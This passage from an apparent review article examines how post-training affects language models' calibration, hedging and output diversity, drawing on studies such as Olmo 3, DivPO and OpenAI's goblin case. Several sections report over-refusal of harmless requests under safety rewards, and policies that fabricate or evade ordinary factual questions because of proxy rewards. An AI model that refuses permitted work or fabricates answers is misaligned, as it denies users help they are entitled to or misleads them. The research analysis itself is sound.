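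Besides preference data, the problem may also come from pretraining text or supervised fine-tuning examples. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how models express uncertainty, also examines biases in both.

### Whether hedges track anything inside the model

A model might use hedges in its own way and still use them consistently. If it wrote "perhaps" whenever its confidence was near 90%, a user could learn to read the word correctly. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested whether models do this, using 13 models and 11 datasets. They estimated a model's internal confidence in a sentence by sampling more answers to the same question and calculating the share that did not contradict the sentence. For each hedge, they then averaged this confidence over all the sentences that contained it.

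The averages held up fairly well within one kind of task. Predicting a sentence's internal confidence from its hedge gave a typical error of 0.08 to 0.16 on new questions from the same dataset, and 0.12 to 0.29 on other datasets. For GPT-5, the error rose from 0.11 to 0.26. A user who had learned what "probably" meant in trivia questions would therefore misread it in another subject.

Internal confidence also differed little from one hedge to another, and whether a model hedged was more informative than which phrase it chose. Most models ranked phrases in a similar order across tasks, but much of this agreement came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan excluded sentences with no hedge, the average rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

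The prompt instructed models to hedge when uncertain, so the results do not show how often they would do so unprompted. Style collapse could also inflate the measure of internal confidence, because a model whose answers have become less varied contradicts itself less often, whether or not it is right. Liu and Cohan point out that internal confidence within a task generally ranged from 0 to 1, but most sentences could still have scored near 1.

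### How rewards can produce over-caution

If reward models penalise doubt, the excessive caution of some assistants needs another explanation. Part of the explanation is that "hedging" covers several habits, including weakening a claim ("I'm not sure it's overwatering") and avoiding one ("Many factors can affect plant health"). Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models judge vagueness poorly, so a reward model can penalise an honest "I'm not sure" and still give high scores to a string of generalities.

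In the clearest experimental case, Wang, Du and colleagues compared two equally accurate proxy reward models. One led policies to fabricate, while the other led them to evade ordinary factual questions. A reward model's accuracy on a test set is therefore not enough to predict which of these behaviours it will encourage.

Safety rewards could have a similar effect through a different mechanism. Suppose a helpful answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0 and a harmful answer loses 10. If a request has a probability p of being harmful to answer, answering it earns 1 − 11p on average. Refusing therefore earns more whenever p exceeds 1/11, or about 9%, even though more than nine in ten such requests may be harmless. If the policy cannot distinguish a question about killing a computer process from a dangerous one, it will refuse both. A policy that could distinguish them better would refuse less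 often under the same reward.

This calculation offers a possible explanation for over-refusal but doesn't measure how common it is. None of the confidence experiments described above used a safety reward. Testing the explanation would require giving the same model harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, before and after safety training. Disclaimers would need to be counted separately from refusals, because a model can answer every question and still add a warning to each answer.

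Benchmark scoring, by contrast, favours confident guessing. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite an argument by Kalai and colleagues that most benchmarks give "I don't know" a zero, the same as a wrong answer. A guess with a 20% chance of being right then scores 0.2 points on average, compared with zero for admitting ignorance. A developer who selects models by such scores will tend to select models that guess confidently, whatever raters prefer.

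### Overconfidence without raters

Training on checkable answers also makes models overconfident, even though the reward involves no human judgement. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems and tested it on a 2024 competition. During training, the model's average confidence, computed from token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Expected calibration error (ECE) can hide overconfidence when accuracy is rising, so they also used a version that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. This measure rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

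In such training, a hesitant correct answer earns at least as much reward as a confident one. Without a bonus for entropy, any mixture of correct responses earns the maximum reward, so Ma and colleagues go too far in arguing that every optimal policy puts all its probability on a single correct response. The rise in confidence they observed must therefore also be partly due to how training proceeded.

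This kind of overconfidence differs from the kind that raters cause in the source of the reward. A checker does not reward a confident tone, while a reward model that favours one can raise stated confidence even when accuracy does not change. The name of the algorithm does not reliably show which source was used, because DPO can use pairs of right and wrong answers, as in the experiment by Xie and colleagues, and GRPO can use a reward model trained on preferences.

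Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were well calibrated on mathematics when they answered at once but underconfident when they reasoned first. When the base models reasoned, they reached the right answer more often than any other, but a sizeable share of samples still reached wrong answers. Post-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on school problems and overconfident on competition problems, so whether a model appears underconfident or overconfident can depend on the difficulty of the test.

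Results also differ on whether confidence gets worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that AUROC, a measure of this separation, declined steadily under GRPO as accuracy improved. In the experiment by Xie and colleagues, AUROC barely changed.

### Restoring calibration

Further fine-tuning can restore much of the lost calibration. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned preference-trained models on multiple-choice questions from a particular field. This reduced expected calibration error from 14–20% to 2–7% while preserving or improving the models' abilities. They attribute the original miscalibration to preference collapse, the tendency to favour one answer far more than raters did, which carries over to the options A to D.

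They also propose a limit on what such repairs can achieve. They define a critical accuracy as the highest that a perfectly calibrated model can reach with current methods. A model below it is in the "calibratable" regime and can in principle become calibrated without losing accuracy. A model that further fine-tuning has pushed above it is in the "non-calibratable" regime, where calibration and accuracy trade off. If the critical accuracy is 60%, for example, a model at 70% would have to lose accuracy to become perfectly calibrated. They place most preference-trained models in the first regime. For models in the second, they add a penalty that moves the model's confidence in each bin towards its accuracy in that bin.

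The proposed trade-off boundary makes more sense as a limit on what fine-tuning can do to the model's own probabilities. It cannot be a limit on calibration in general, because a model with 70% accuracy can get an ECE of zero by keeping its answers and reporting 70% confidence for every one, even though that confidence would be useless for finding mistakes.

Fine-tuning can also make a model's confidence more useful. Xie and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on correct answers that the model itself had produced, which preserved its style of reasoning. They then had both the original and fine-tuned models look up a source whenever their confidence in a trivia answer fell below a threshold. As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the original model's lookups increased only from 25% of questions to 31%, because nearly all its confidence values were close to 0 or 1. The fine-tuned model's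 lookups increased from 2% to 84%. Fine-tuning slightly reduced accuracy on trivia without lookups, from 54.2% to 52.5%.

Sahoo also corrected the models' probabilities after training, without changing the models themselves. The correction, fitted on 200 questions, cut ECE by 40% to 64% in all three models. The sycophantic model's ECE fell to 0.042, slightly above the control's 0.037 but below the 0.060 of the model that training started from. This is hard to reconcile with Sahoo's conclusion that sycophancy training leaves lasting damage.

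Stated confidence calls for different remedies. Leng and colleagues changed the reward calculation in PPO to

reward = r + 2(r − r̄)(s − 0.5)

where r is the score of the answer without its confidence statement, r̄ is a running average of such scores, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. An answer that scores 1 point above average gains 0.8 points if the model states 90% confidence. An answer 1 point below average loses 0.8 for the same statement, and gains 0.8 if the model states 10%. On commonsense questions that Llama3-8B answered directly, ECE fell from 0.173 with ordinary PPO to 0.046, but AUROC hardly changed (0.582 and 0.584). The model's confidence came down to a more realistic level without getting better at identifying wrong answers. One reason may be that the method uses the reward model's score as a stand-in for correctness.

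Ma and colleagues trained a model to give its confidence after its reasoning and rewarded the two separately, so that the reward for correct answers did not also affect the stated confidence. The confidence target combined whether the individual answer was correct with the share of correct answers in a group of samples. Across five mathematics benchmarks, accuracy matched that of ordinary GRPO, and expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.128, compared with 0.435 for the original model.

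Reinforcement learning can't reward a model for stating 60% confidence if the model always states 95%. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that this limits five existing methods, and that all five do better after supervised fine-tuning on calibrated examples.

Training a model's stated confidence to match its computed probability does not ensure good calibration. *Direct Confidence Alignment* (2025) does this with DPO, without reference to whether the answers are right. If the model computes 95% for answers that are right 80% of the time, fully successful training would make it state 95%, which is overconfident. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) instead uses the pretrained model, which is usually better calibrated, to guide corrections to the post-trained model's confidence.

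The easiest remedy to apply requires no training. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues show the model its own answer as though the user had written it, then ask the model for a confidence estimate. On their test, this lowered ECE by an average of 10 to 26 points, depending on how they asked. The method helps software that checks answers out of the user's view, but it does not change the wording of the answer the user has already read.

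## Where in training variety is lost and what restores it

A chat assistant goes through supervised fine-tuning before preference training, so either stage may be responsible if its answers all sound alike. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared the two stages under controlled conditions. They trained two base models first with supervised fine-tuning and then with RLHF, and tested both versions on summarising and following instructions. The RLHF versions did better on prompts unlike the training data, and their advantage grew as the prompts became less familiar. But their summaries were less varied in wording and meaning. Variety fell both among summaries of the same post and across summaries of different posts.

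Later papers often cite this result without its main qualification. As Skobelev and colleagues point out, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in variety on instruction following, the task closer to what chat assistants do. The comparison also begins with a fine-tuned model, so it doesn't show how much variety fine-tuning had already removed. Measuring that requires checkpoints from every stage of training, which few developers release.

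### Three lineages from one base model

The Olmo 3 models, from the Allen Institute for AI, come with such checkpoints. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested 13 of them, each with about 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks ranging from mathematics to fiction. They drew 16 answers to each prompt and measured variety mainly by the mean pairwise embedding distance between them. For models that reason before answering, they compared only the final answers.

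The checkpoints belong to three lineages that share a base model. Think models learn to reason before answering. They go through supervised fine-tuning on about 2.3 million examples written by the models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, then DPO on about 200,000 pairs, then reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Instruct models answer directly and go through the same three stages, but their fine-tuning examples come from a wider range of sources. RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

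| Lineage | Change at supervised fine-tuning | Change at DPO | Change at reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no such stage | no such stage | −7 | 93% |

The changes are percentages of the base model's variety, averaged over the 15 tasks. The average Vendi score, or effective number of different answers among the 16 samples, fell from about 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8 in the finished Think and Instruct models. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it fell to 1.3, so the 16 samples had little more variety than a single answer. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6. The base model would probably have varied more at its recommended temperature of 1.0, so these figures may understate the loss.

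Preference training (the DPO stage) was neither the first nor the largest source of lost variety in either lineage. In the Think models, little variety remained by the time DPO began. DPO's share of the loss is harder to interpret in the Instruct models, because their fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model. Variety had already fallen by 62% before this second round of fine-tuning, which raised it by 24 points. DPO then lowered it by 23 points, and much of what it removed may have been variety that the second round had just restored.

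Karouzos and colleagues attribute the steep early fall in variety in the Think models to the models' training data. They reason that a model imitating two similarly trained teachers will learn a narrow range of answers, however many examples it sees. This is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the number of teachers, and Think and Instruct also differ in their starting point and in the kind of answer they learn to write. They write in the abstract that data composition determines the collapse, but their design can establish only that the two vary together, which is how they put it in the discussion.

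They tested whether reasoning before answering reduced variety. When they made the Think models answer immediately, variety stayed about the same on nearly every task, although accuracy dropped by 18% on GSM8K and by 32% on harder geometry problems. Stories became slightly more varied, which suggests the reasoning had imposed some structure on them.

The 93% for RL-Zero is weak evidence that reinforcement learning is harmless, because these models had not improved much, and a model that has changed little will keep most of its variety. They solved 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. When the developers applied reinforcement learning to the Instruct model, it removed 37% of the base model's variety on GSM8K, more than any other stage except fine-tuning.

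Karouzos and colleagues also suggest that dropping the KL penalty, as RL-Zero does, may help preserve variety. But this cannot explain the difference, because the Think and Instruct lineages also used no KL penalty during reinforcement learning, and Instruct still lost variety. The type of reward may matter more. RL-Zero models rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's variety, while those rewarded for working code kept 88%.

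### Removing wrong answers and narrowing right ones

Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes, and losing those is desirable. Karouzos and colleagues separated this loss from real narrowing on six tasks with checkable answers by measuring variety both among all 16 answers and among only the correct ones.

Suppose the average distance is 0.40 between a base model's answers and 0.20 between its correct answers. After training, these distances are 0.15 and 0.12. Total variety has fallen by 0.25, but variety among correct answers by only 0.08, so about a third of the loss is real narrowing and the rest comes from removing errors.

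In the Olmo 3 models, the share of lost variety that was real narrowing depended on the task. It was 83% on IFEval, where a model must obey instructions such as a word limit, 57% to 64% on mathematics, and, on two programming benchmarks, 38% for MBPP and less than 10% for HumanEval. The code figures may be too low, because general-purpose text embeddings can miss differences in how programs work. When the researchers compared the structure of correct programs directly, those from the Think model were much alike. The method also leaves out any prompt with fewer than two correct answers. The base model has more of these prompts, so its figure rests on easier ones, where correct answers may vary less.

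The narrowing reduces the benefit of majority voting, in which a system samples many answers and returns the most common one. On GSM8K, voting raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Think's by only 0.4. But Think was already right 93% of the time, so it could have gained at most 7 points. A comparison at equal accuracy is fairer. On a set of algebra problems, one RL-Zero model and the Think model without its reasoning both scored about 49%. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied, and voting raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model. On TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to elicit common misconceptions, voting made every model less accurate because the most frequent answer was often a misconception.

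A user who wants several good answers may still be better off with a preference-tuned model. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025), Shypula and colleagues count variety only among outputs of sufficient quality, and find more of it in preference-tuned models. These models can still have less variety overall. Suppose a base model writes 16 poems, of which only three are readable, and those three are all different. A tuned model writes 16 readable poems that fall into five groups of similar poems. The tuned model then gives the user five distinct usable poems instead of three.

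### Better stories that resemble one another

Fiction has no wrong answers to remove, so the loss of variety there is harder to defend. On a set of creative writing prompts, the base model's Vendi score was 6.9, the highest of any task, but it fell to about 2.6 in both Think and Instruct. A language model acting as judge still preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The base model is a weak comparison because it has had no training in following a writing prompt, but a developer who looked only at this win rate would not notice the loss. RL-Zero models, whose training included no reward for good fiction, kept almost all of their variety on these prompts and won about 50% of comparisons.

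Word-level variety moved in the opposite direction. Karouzos and colleagues measured it with a length-corrected version of distinct n-grams. For the Think model's stories, this score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while the embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The same pattern appeared on other open-ended tasks. Repetition within the base model's own stories may explain part of its low score, but the result still shows that counting words can suggest variety has increased when a model's 16 stories have become more alike.

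The plots of the stories still differed, even though their themes and manner had converged. A third measure uses a classifier to judge whether pairs of answers agree with or contradict one another, and a score above 1 means that contradictions predominate. On stories, Think scored 1.12, Instruct 1.02 and RL-Zero 1.15.

On questions about contested values, the fine-tuned Think lineage lost 78% of its variety, but its answers still contradicted one another more often than they agreed. Instruct's ratio of contradictions to agreements fell below 1 on the same questions. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether Think's contradictions reflected a real range of opinions or just inconsistency, and they did not measure which opinions had disappeared.

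### Evidence that points to DPO

In other studies, preference training accounts for more of the loss. Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025), cited by Karouzos and colleagues, found that variety in story generation fell most steeply at DPO. O'Mahony and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, found that supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training affected different forms of variety, one in the model's next-token predictions and the other in its complete outputs. A researcher who measured only one form could therefore reach a different conclusion about which stage was responsible.

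In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked models to answer randomly with specified probabilities, such as A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. After 200 calls, they compared the results with the request using total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. In this example, a model that always answers A has a distance of 0.3, and a perfect sampler has a distance of 0.

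In OLMo 2, the predecessor of the models that Karouzos and colleagues tested, the average distance rose at every stage, from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The increase was largest after DPO, but only by 0.005 (0.090 compared with 0.085 after fine-tuning). When Jang and colleagues repeated their tests of three other base models with a different random seed, the averages moved by 0.02 to 0.04, so this evidence can't show which of the two stages had the larger effect.

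Two further results show that the failure can occur without preference training. The average distance for Mistral-7B rose from 0.20 to 0.45 after instruction tuning that its developer describes as supervised only. Jang and colleagues also scaled up the change that supervised fine-tuning had made to OLMo 2's parameters by a quarter, with no further training. The distance rose to 0.410, almost exactly the level the released model reached after DPO. Extra training alone is not enough to cause the failure, because a version of Qwen2.5 that its developer had trained further on code sampled slightly better than the original base model.

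Studies disagree less than they first appear to about which stage removes the most variety, because DPO can remove only the variety that fine-tuning leaves. Its share of the loss therefore looks small after fine-tuning on a narrow dataset and large after fine-tuning on a broad one. The stage with the steepest fall depends on the training recipe, so a result from one recipe does not generalise to preference training as a whole.

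### Models that vary too much

These studies all compare a trained model with an earlier version of itself. Skobelev and colleagues instead compared models with people, and found that some models' answers are too varied. They used the collision ratio, which is the probability that two of a model's answers match divided by the probability that two people's answers match. If people split 50:30:20 over three options, two people's answers match 38% of the time. If a model splits 90:5:5, two of its answers match about 82% of the time, giving a ratio of 2.1. A ratio below 1 means that the model's answers vary more than people's, which they call over-dispersion.

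The researchers tested four small instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Qwen families. On three large opinion surveys, with prompts that each described a demographic group, three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth was close to 1. On programming problems, exact matches are too rare to count, so they compared the structure of the programs. Both Gemma models were less varied than human programmers, but both Qwen models were more varied, and the lowest ratio was 0.74.

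Some of the model's extra variety probably consists of errors, because its programs only had to be valid Python, while the human programs were all accepted solutions. Still, a finished model is not always less varied than people, since the same Qwen model with 4 billion parameters was too uniform on surveys but too varied on code.

Supervised fine-tuning on human answers moved the models towards the human level, whether they started above or below it. With more than about 3,000 survey examples, every model's median ratio was within 10% of 1 on every survey. Smaller datasets could move a model away from the human level. The one that started closest to it rose to a ratio of 2.2 on one survey before it recovered. These results support Karouzos and colleagues' explanation for the Think models, since fine-tuning appears to reproduce whatever variety its data contain. Data from thousands of survey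 respondents contain much more variety than data from two language models.

### Absent by default or lost altogether

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, distinguish default collapse from a loss of steerability. In default collapse, a model always gives the same answer unless asked for another, but it may still be able to produce the others. In a loss of steerability, it fails to adopt another view even when the prompt explicitly asks for it. For example, an assistant that suggests a recipe with meat to a stranger has a default. If it still does so after the user says that they are vegan, the problem is more serious.

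To see whether one leads to the other, they trained models on everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, such as one that favours individual choice and one that favours the group. The dilemmas covered six such dimensions of cultural value, and each training run rewarded only one side of one dimension. They applied supervised fine-tuning to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO to GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF to Llama 3.1.

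With supervised fine-tuning, models chose the trained side by default on nearly all new questions well before the end of the first pass through the data. Steerability declined with further training and with a weaker KL penalty in DPO or RLHF. Both changes extended to areas of life that the training questions had not covered. Preference training can therefore damage steerability as well as the default, although supervised fine-tuning did so too.

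The researchers then tested whether the models were unable to follow the instruction or refused to. They showed each model the same two answers with a description of one side and asked which answer matched it. On most questions where steering failed, the model also matched the description to the wrong answer, so outright refusal explained little of the loss.

Despite this result, the model may still be able to distinguish the two views. The test offers the same pair of options as the training did, so a model could fail it simply from a strong habit of picking the individualist option. Some models could still argue for the opposing view in their own words after they had stopped choosing it from a list, though this ability also declined with more training. Stronger evidence comes from fine-tuning on the matching questions alone, which restored much of the lost steerability and left the default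 mostly unchanged. Because the capability returned so readily, it was probably inaccessible rather than erased. The experiments are also deliberately extreme, since they push a model towards one side of one issue, whereas commercial training mixes many aims.

Jang and colleagues found a similar gap between what models produce and what they can describe. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o answered 42 in 78% of calls. With each of the eight prompts that requested one sample at a time, the average distance from the target distribution was at least 0.43. It fell to 0.03 when the researchers asked for the whole distribution in a single reply. However, the prompt had already stated the target, so the model only needed to repeat it, which makes the contrast less impressive.

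Their test on public opinion is more informative because the prompt did not contain the answer. They had GPT-4o answer 100 survey questions as 100 different people. The distance between the combined answers and the real survey results was 0.46. Asking the model once for the distribution of opinion reduced the distance to 0.22, so the model evidently had information about the range of opinion that repeated sampling did not reveal. When each simulated person must answer separately, varying the option order and question wording between calls reduced the error by 21%.

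### Asking for several answers at once

Verbalized Sampling uses this gap to restore variety. The user asks for five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each, instead of one joke. Zhang and colleagues report that this made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as direct prompting did. Because the method doesn't change the model's parameters, the model must already have been able to produce any good new answers that result. This conflicts with Karouzos and colleagues, who conclude that changes at the time of use cannot solve the problem. However, their evidence came only from removing reasoning, and they did not test prompts that ask for several answers.

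The probabilities requested in Verbalized Sampling may contribute little to diversity. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares the method with a plain request to list many answers, using a coverage score that rises as a model gives more of the valid answers. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, the plain request scored 92% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 93% for GPT-4o. The original Verbalized Sampling prompt scored 89% and 78%. Adding probabilities to the plain request made almost no difference for Llama and lowered GPT-4o's score to 87%.

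The benefit seems to come mainly from putting the answers in one reply, where the model can avoid repeating what it has already written. Separate calls have no access to one another's answers, so each tends to return the model's most likely one. The remedy therefore helps someone who wants a list of ideas, but it doesn't help when a thousand users each ask for one story and get much the same one.

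### Changing the preference pairs

Remedies that change training are a more direct test of cause, because if changing one ingredient restores variety, that ingredient can at least affect it. Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO) keeps DPO's loss and changes only the choice of pairs. For each prompt, Lanchantin and colleagues sample a pool of answers and score them with a reward model. Ordinary DPO would pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. In DivPO, the chosen answer is the most unusual of the good answers, and the rejected answer is the most typical of the bad ones. A threshold sets how far below the top score an answer can fall and still count as good.

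In one test, researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. Before any DPO or DivPO training, the model named more than 10% of its characters Astrid. The researchers generated 10,000 characters from each version of the model and measured variety by dividing the number of distinct values by the number of valid outputs.

| Training | Distinct values, average of three attributes | Valid outputs |
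|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1% | 45.5% |
| DPO | 20.4% | 99.3% |
| DivPO | 45.0% | 98.7% |
| Online DPO | 8.5% | 99.99% |
| Online DivPO | 54.1% | 99.8% |

The DivPO rows use word frequency to identify unusual answers. In online training, the model keeps generating new answers to learn from. The 45.6% improvement reported in the paper's summary is the difference in percentage points between the two online methods. In relative terms, DivPO produced more than six times as many distinct values as the other method. A reward model gave all versions nearly the same quality score.

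The percentages in the first two rows are not a fair comparison, because the share of distinct values tends to fall as a model produces more valid outputs. The untrained model's 24.1% corresponds to about 1,100 distinct values per attribute, and DPO's 20.4% to about 2,000, so ordinary DPO did not clearly reduce variety. Online DPO reduced it to about 850 distinct values per attribute. As a model that learns from its own answers produces less varied answers, it has fewer kinds of answer to learn from, which speeds up the collapse.

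Both methods use the same loss and the same beta of 0.1, so the results show that DPO's loss does not by itself make a model's answers converge. Convergence also depends heavily on which answers appear as chosen and rejected. This fits the argument that raters' preference for typical text contributes to collapse, although the pairs in this experiment came from automatic scores, not raters.

The same gain in variety lowered quality more in longer texts. In a test that asked for five keywords for a story title, one setting of DivPO gave 74.6% more distinct words than DPO, with a 6.4% lower quality score. The original Llama model then wrote full stories from the keywords. Stories from DPO's keywords had 708 distinct words and a quality score of 0.1638, and those from the original model's keywords had 766 and 0.1609. Stories from DivPO's keywords had 784 distinct words at a score of 0.1603 in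 one setting and 921 at 0.1528 in another. No DivPO setting beat the original model on both measures. The number of distinct words is also a doubtful measure of variety in fiction, since the Olmo 3 stories became more similar in meaning while their vocabulary grew.

Newer methods try to stop a model from narrowing as it learns from its own answers. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) makes variety part of the reward. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains a model with special tokens that each trigger a different mode of answering, so a developer can vary the answers by changing the token. *PRISM* (2026) also lets users control variety when they sample. It reports that variety then survived reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, but collapsed when training began from ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Dierking and colleagues let the developer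 specify how often each point of view should appear, and train the model to match those shares while still raising its reward. In their experiments, this raised the reward on one dimension of values and moved the model's default views on another closer to the target.

### Weighting entropy separately

Slocum and colleagues think the KL penalty ties variety too closely to the reference model, and they tested this by giving entropy a separate weight. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, acts like a higher temperature applied to whole answers instead of single tokens. When they asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor, ordinary DPO repeatedly produced a Dr. Amelia with an ailing father. Raising the per-token temperature to 1.4 brought new names but also strings of nonsense. Soft Preference Learning produced new characters and family relationships with far less nonsense.

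Soft Preference Learning offered a better trade-off than DPO with a raised temperature on all nine pairs of quality and variety measures that the researchers tested. On six of these pairs, it also beat the standard sampling methods that discard improbable tokens. Quality still fell as the weight on entropy grew, but the text did not become mostly nonsensical even at extreme settings.

The extra variety helped only when the first attempt was likely to fail. On easy and medium mathematics problems, ordinary DPO did best. On the hardest school problems, with 128 attempts each, Soft Preference Learning was 10% more accurate than DPO and 4% more accurate than DPO at a higher temperature. It needed only 84 attempts to match DPO's result after 128. Soft Preference Learning also improved calibration on multiple-choice questions. DPO had made the model less well calibrated than the fine-tuned version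 it started from, but a larger weight on entropy made it better calibrated than that version without reducing accuracy.

These gains show that the training objective affects variety, as the theory predicts, but not that it caused all of the original loss. Flattening a model's distribution adds variety whatever made the distribution narrow, including a narrow fine-tuning set. All the models in these experiments had already been fine-tuned, and the comparison was with DPO, so the results cannot show how much of the base model's variety returned.

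### Entropy without a reference model

Entropy alone is a poor substitute for variety. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) removed the reference model from the objective and rewarded entropy instead. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and had GPT-4o mini compare the models' summaries with reference summaries.

At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which works well with a KL penalty, every model quickly became over-optimised whatever the size of the entropy bonus. At 10⁻⁷, the smallest and largest models trained stably. The smallest did just as well without the bonus, so the lower learning rate had prevented the over-optimisation. The 2.8-billion-parameter model never improved on its fine-tuned starting point, even at 5 × 10⁻⁸.

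Entropy rose in the runs that failed and fell in the stable ones, the opposite of what we would expect if higher entropy protected against over-optimisation. This happened because the entropy bonus adds to the reward in proportion to the average of −log p over an answer's tokens. An answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.5 receives a bonus of 0.69 times the bonus weight, while one whose tokens each have a probability of 0.05 receives 3.0 times the weight. The policy can therefore raise its reward by writing improbable text, whether or not the text is good. Unlike a KL penalty, the bonus does not pull the policy back towards the reference model.

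As a check, Çağatan and Akgün penalised entropy instead of rewarding it. The smallest model then trained without over-optimisation at the higher learning rate, which suggests that the entropy bonus had been contributing to the problem. The change did not prevent over-optimisation in the 2.8-billion-parameter model. They ran each configuration only once, so some of the differences between model sizes may be chance.

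Soft Preference Learning also rewards entropy, but it keeps a term that penalises answers that are improbable under the reference model. It also trains on a fixed set of preference pairs, whereas the failed runs kept generating new text. Çağatan and Akgün note that SimPO, a method for fixed pairs that they derive from the same entropy objective, works well without a reference model. An entropy bonus therefore needs something else, such as a reference model or a fixed set of answers, to keep the policy close to sensible text.

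## What deployed models show

Outsiders can measure how a deployed assistant writes, but they usually have to guess what its training rewarded. OpenAI knew what it had rewarded, and its *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' frequent creature metaphors to a single reward signal. This is the best-documented case of a style habit that training produced by accident.

### The goblin case

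After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across the word "goblin" a few times asked for it to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Neither increase seemed alarming at the time.

Mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4. A second analysis found them concentrated among users who had selected "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of "goblin" mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. The personality's system prompt asked for playful language, which explained part of the difference but not why mentions kept rising from one model to the next. OpenAI therefore examined the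 training.

OpenAI says the habit grew through a feedback loop. A reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality favoured playful answers, some of which contained creature words. Reinforcement learning made these words more common in the answers the model generated during training. Some of those answers became examples for supervised fine-tuning, which made the model even more likely to use the words.

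To test the first link, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The Nerdy reward tended to score answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. If the reward were unrelated to the words and to anything that goes with them, this would happen in about half. Because the compared answers were to the same task, the result can't be explained by some tasks producing both more goblins and higher scores. The reward may have favoured the words themselves or something else about those answers, such as a more playful style, but the habit would spread in either case.

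OpenAI then tracked mentions during training, both with and without the Nerdy prompt. The reward applied only when the prompt was present, yet mentions grew by nearly the same relative proportion without it. For example, if the share of answers with a goblin rose from 2% to 6% with the prompt and from 0.02% to 0.06% without it, both shares would have tripled, though goblins would still be rare without the prompt. The similar growth is good evidence that the habit spread beyond the condition in which it earned a reward. A second training run without the Nerdy reward would have provided stronger evidence, because something else in training could have raised both rates.

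The evidence that the habit passed into later training data comes from a search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, which found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". The search also found other overused creatures, including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. OpenAI does not report how much these examples contributed to the habit. GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality, which is consistent with the habit having passed into the data. But its training began before OpenAI found the cause, so the reward itself may also have contributed.

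OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words from its training data. For GPT-5.5, which was already in training, it added an instruction to the prompt in Codex.

The case shows that a narrow reward can change how a model writes in unrelated conversations. It is weaker evidence about human taste, because OpenAI does not say whether the Nerdy reward was learned from people's comparisons.

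### Do raters favour the overused words?

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked whether raters' choices could explain why many chatbots overuse words such as "delve" and "intricate". They first had two versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue about 9,900 medical abstracts published in 2020, before chatbots were common. One was the base model, and the other had been tuned with instruction and preference training. "Underscore" appeared 4 times per million words in the base model's text and 125 times in the tuned model's. Of the 814 words that the tuned model used significantly more often than the base model, 813 were also more common in its text than in the human originals.

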